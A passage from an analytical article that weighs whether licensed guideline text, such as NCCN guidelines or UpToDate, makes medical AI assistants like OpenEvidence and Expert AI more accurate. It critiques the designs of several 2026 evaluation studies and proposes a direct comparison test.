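Neither study can show whether licensed text makes answers about rules more accurate, because neither graded answers against a named guideline that general models couldn't access. The NYU team finished collecting OpenEvidence's answers in February 2026, two months before OpenEvidence added the NCCN guidelines. Real-POCQi came after that and included cancer questions, but its doctors judged which answer seemed more accurate without an official text to grade against.

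The systems also differ in much more than their sources. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation for doctors, which could include better search and clearer answers as well as better sources. A weaker underlying model could also have cancelled out the benefit of licensed text in the NYU study, as it may have done in the neurology experiment.

The closest thing to a test of closed text comes from Wolters Kluwer. Dardas and colleagues put 1,669 questions to Expert AI and two unnamed general models, and marked the answers against more than 15,000 criteria. The general models left out expected information more often, with about one extra omission for every seven questions. But UpToDate's editors wrote the criteria, so a general model could lose marks for leaving out something that only its editors consider important. The result is good evidence that a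 tool with access to UpToDate gives answers closer to UpToDate's, but weaker evidence that those answers are better for patients.

Real citations don't guarantee a correct answer either. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked 4,979 references from OpenEvidence and confirmed none as invented. They didn't test whether the references supported the answers, so they could have missed answers that misread a rule or left part of it out.

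A direct test would run the same assistant on the same questions with and without its licensed documents. Only OpenEvidence or Wolters Kluwer could easily do that. Outsiders could start with Real-POCQi, because its questions, answers and ratings are public. They could select the questions that depend on an NCCN guideline and, with the NCCN's permission, have oncologists mark the existing answers against the edition in force in June 2026. If OpenEvidence's lead were much larger on those questions than on questions answered by free guidelines, licensed text would be a likely reason.
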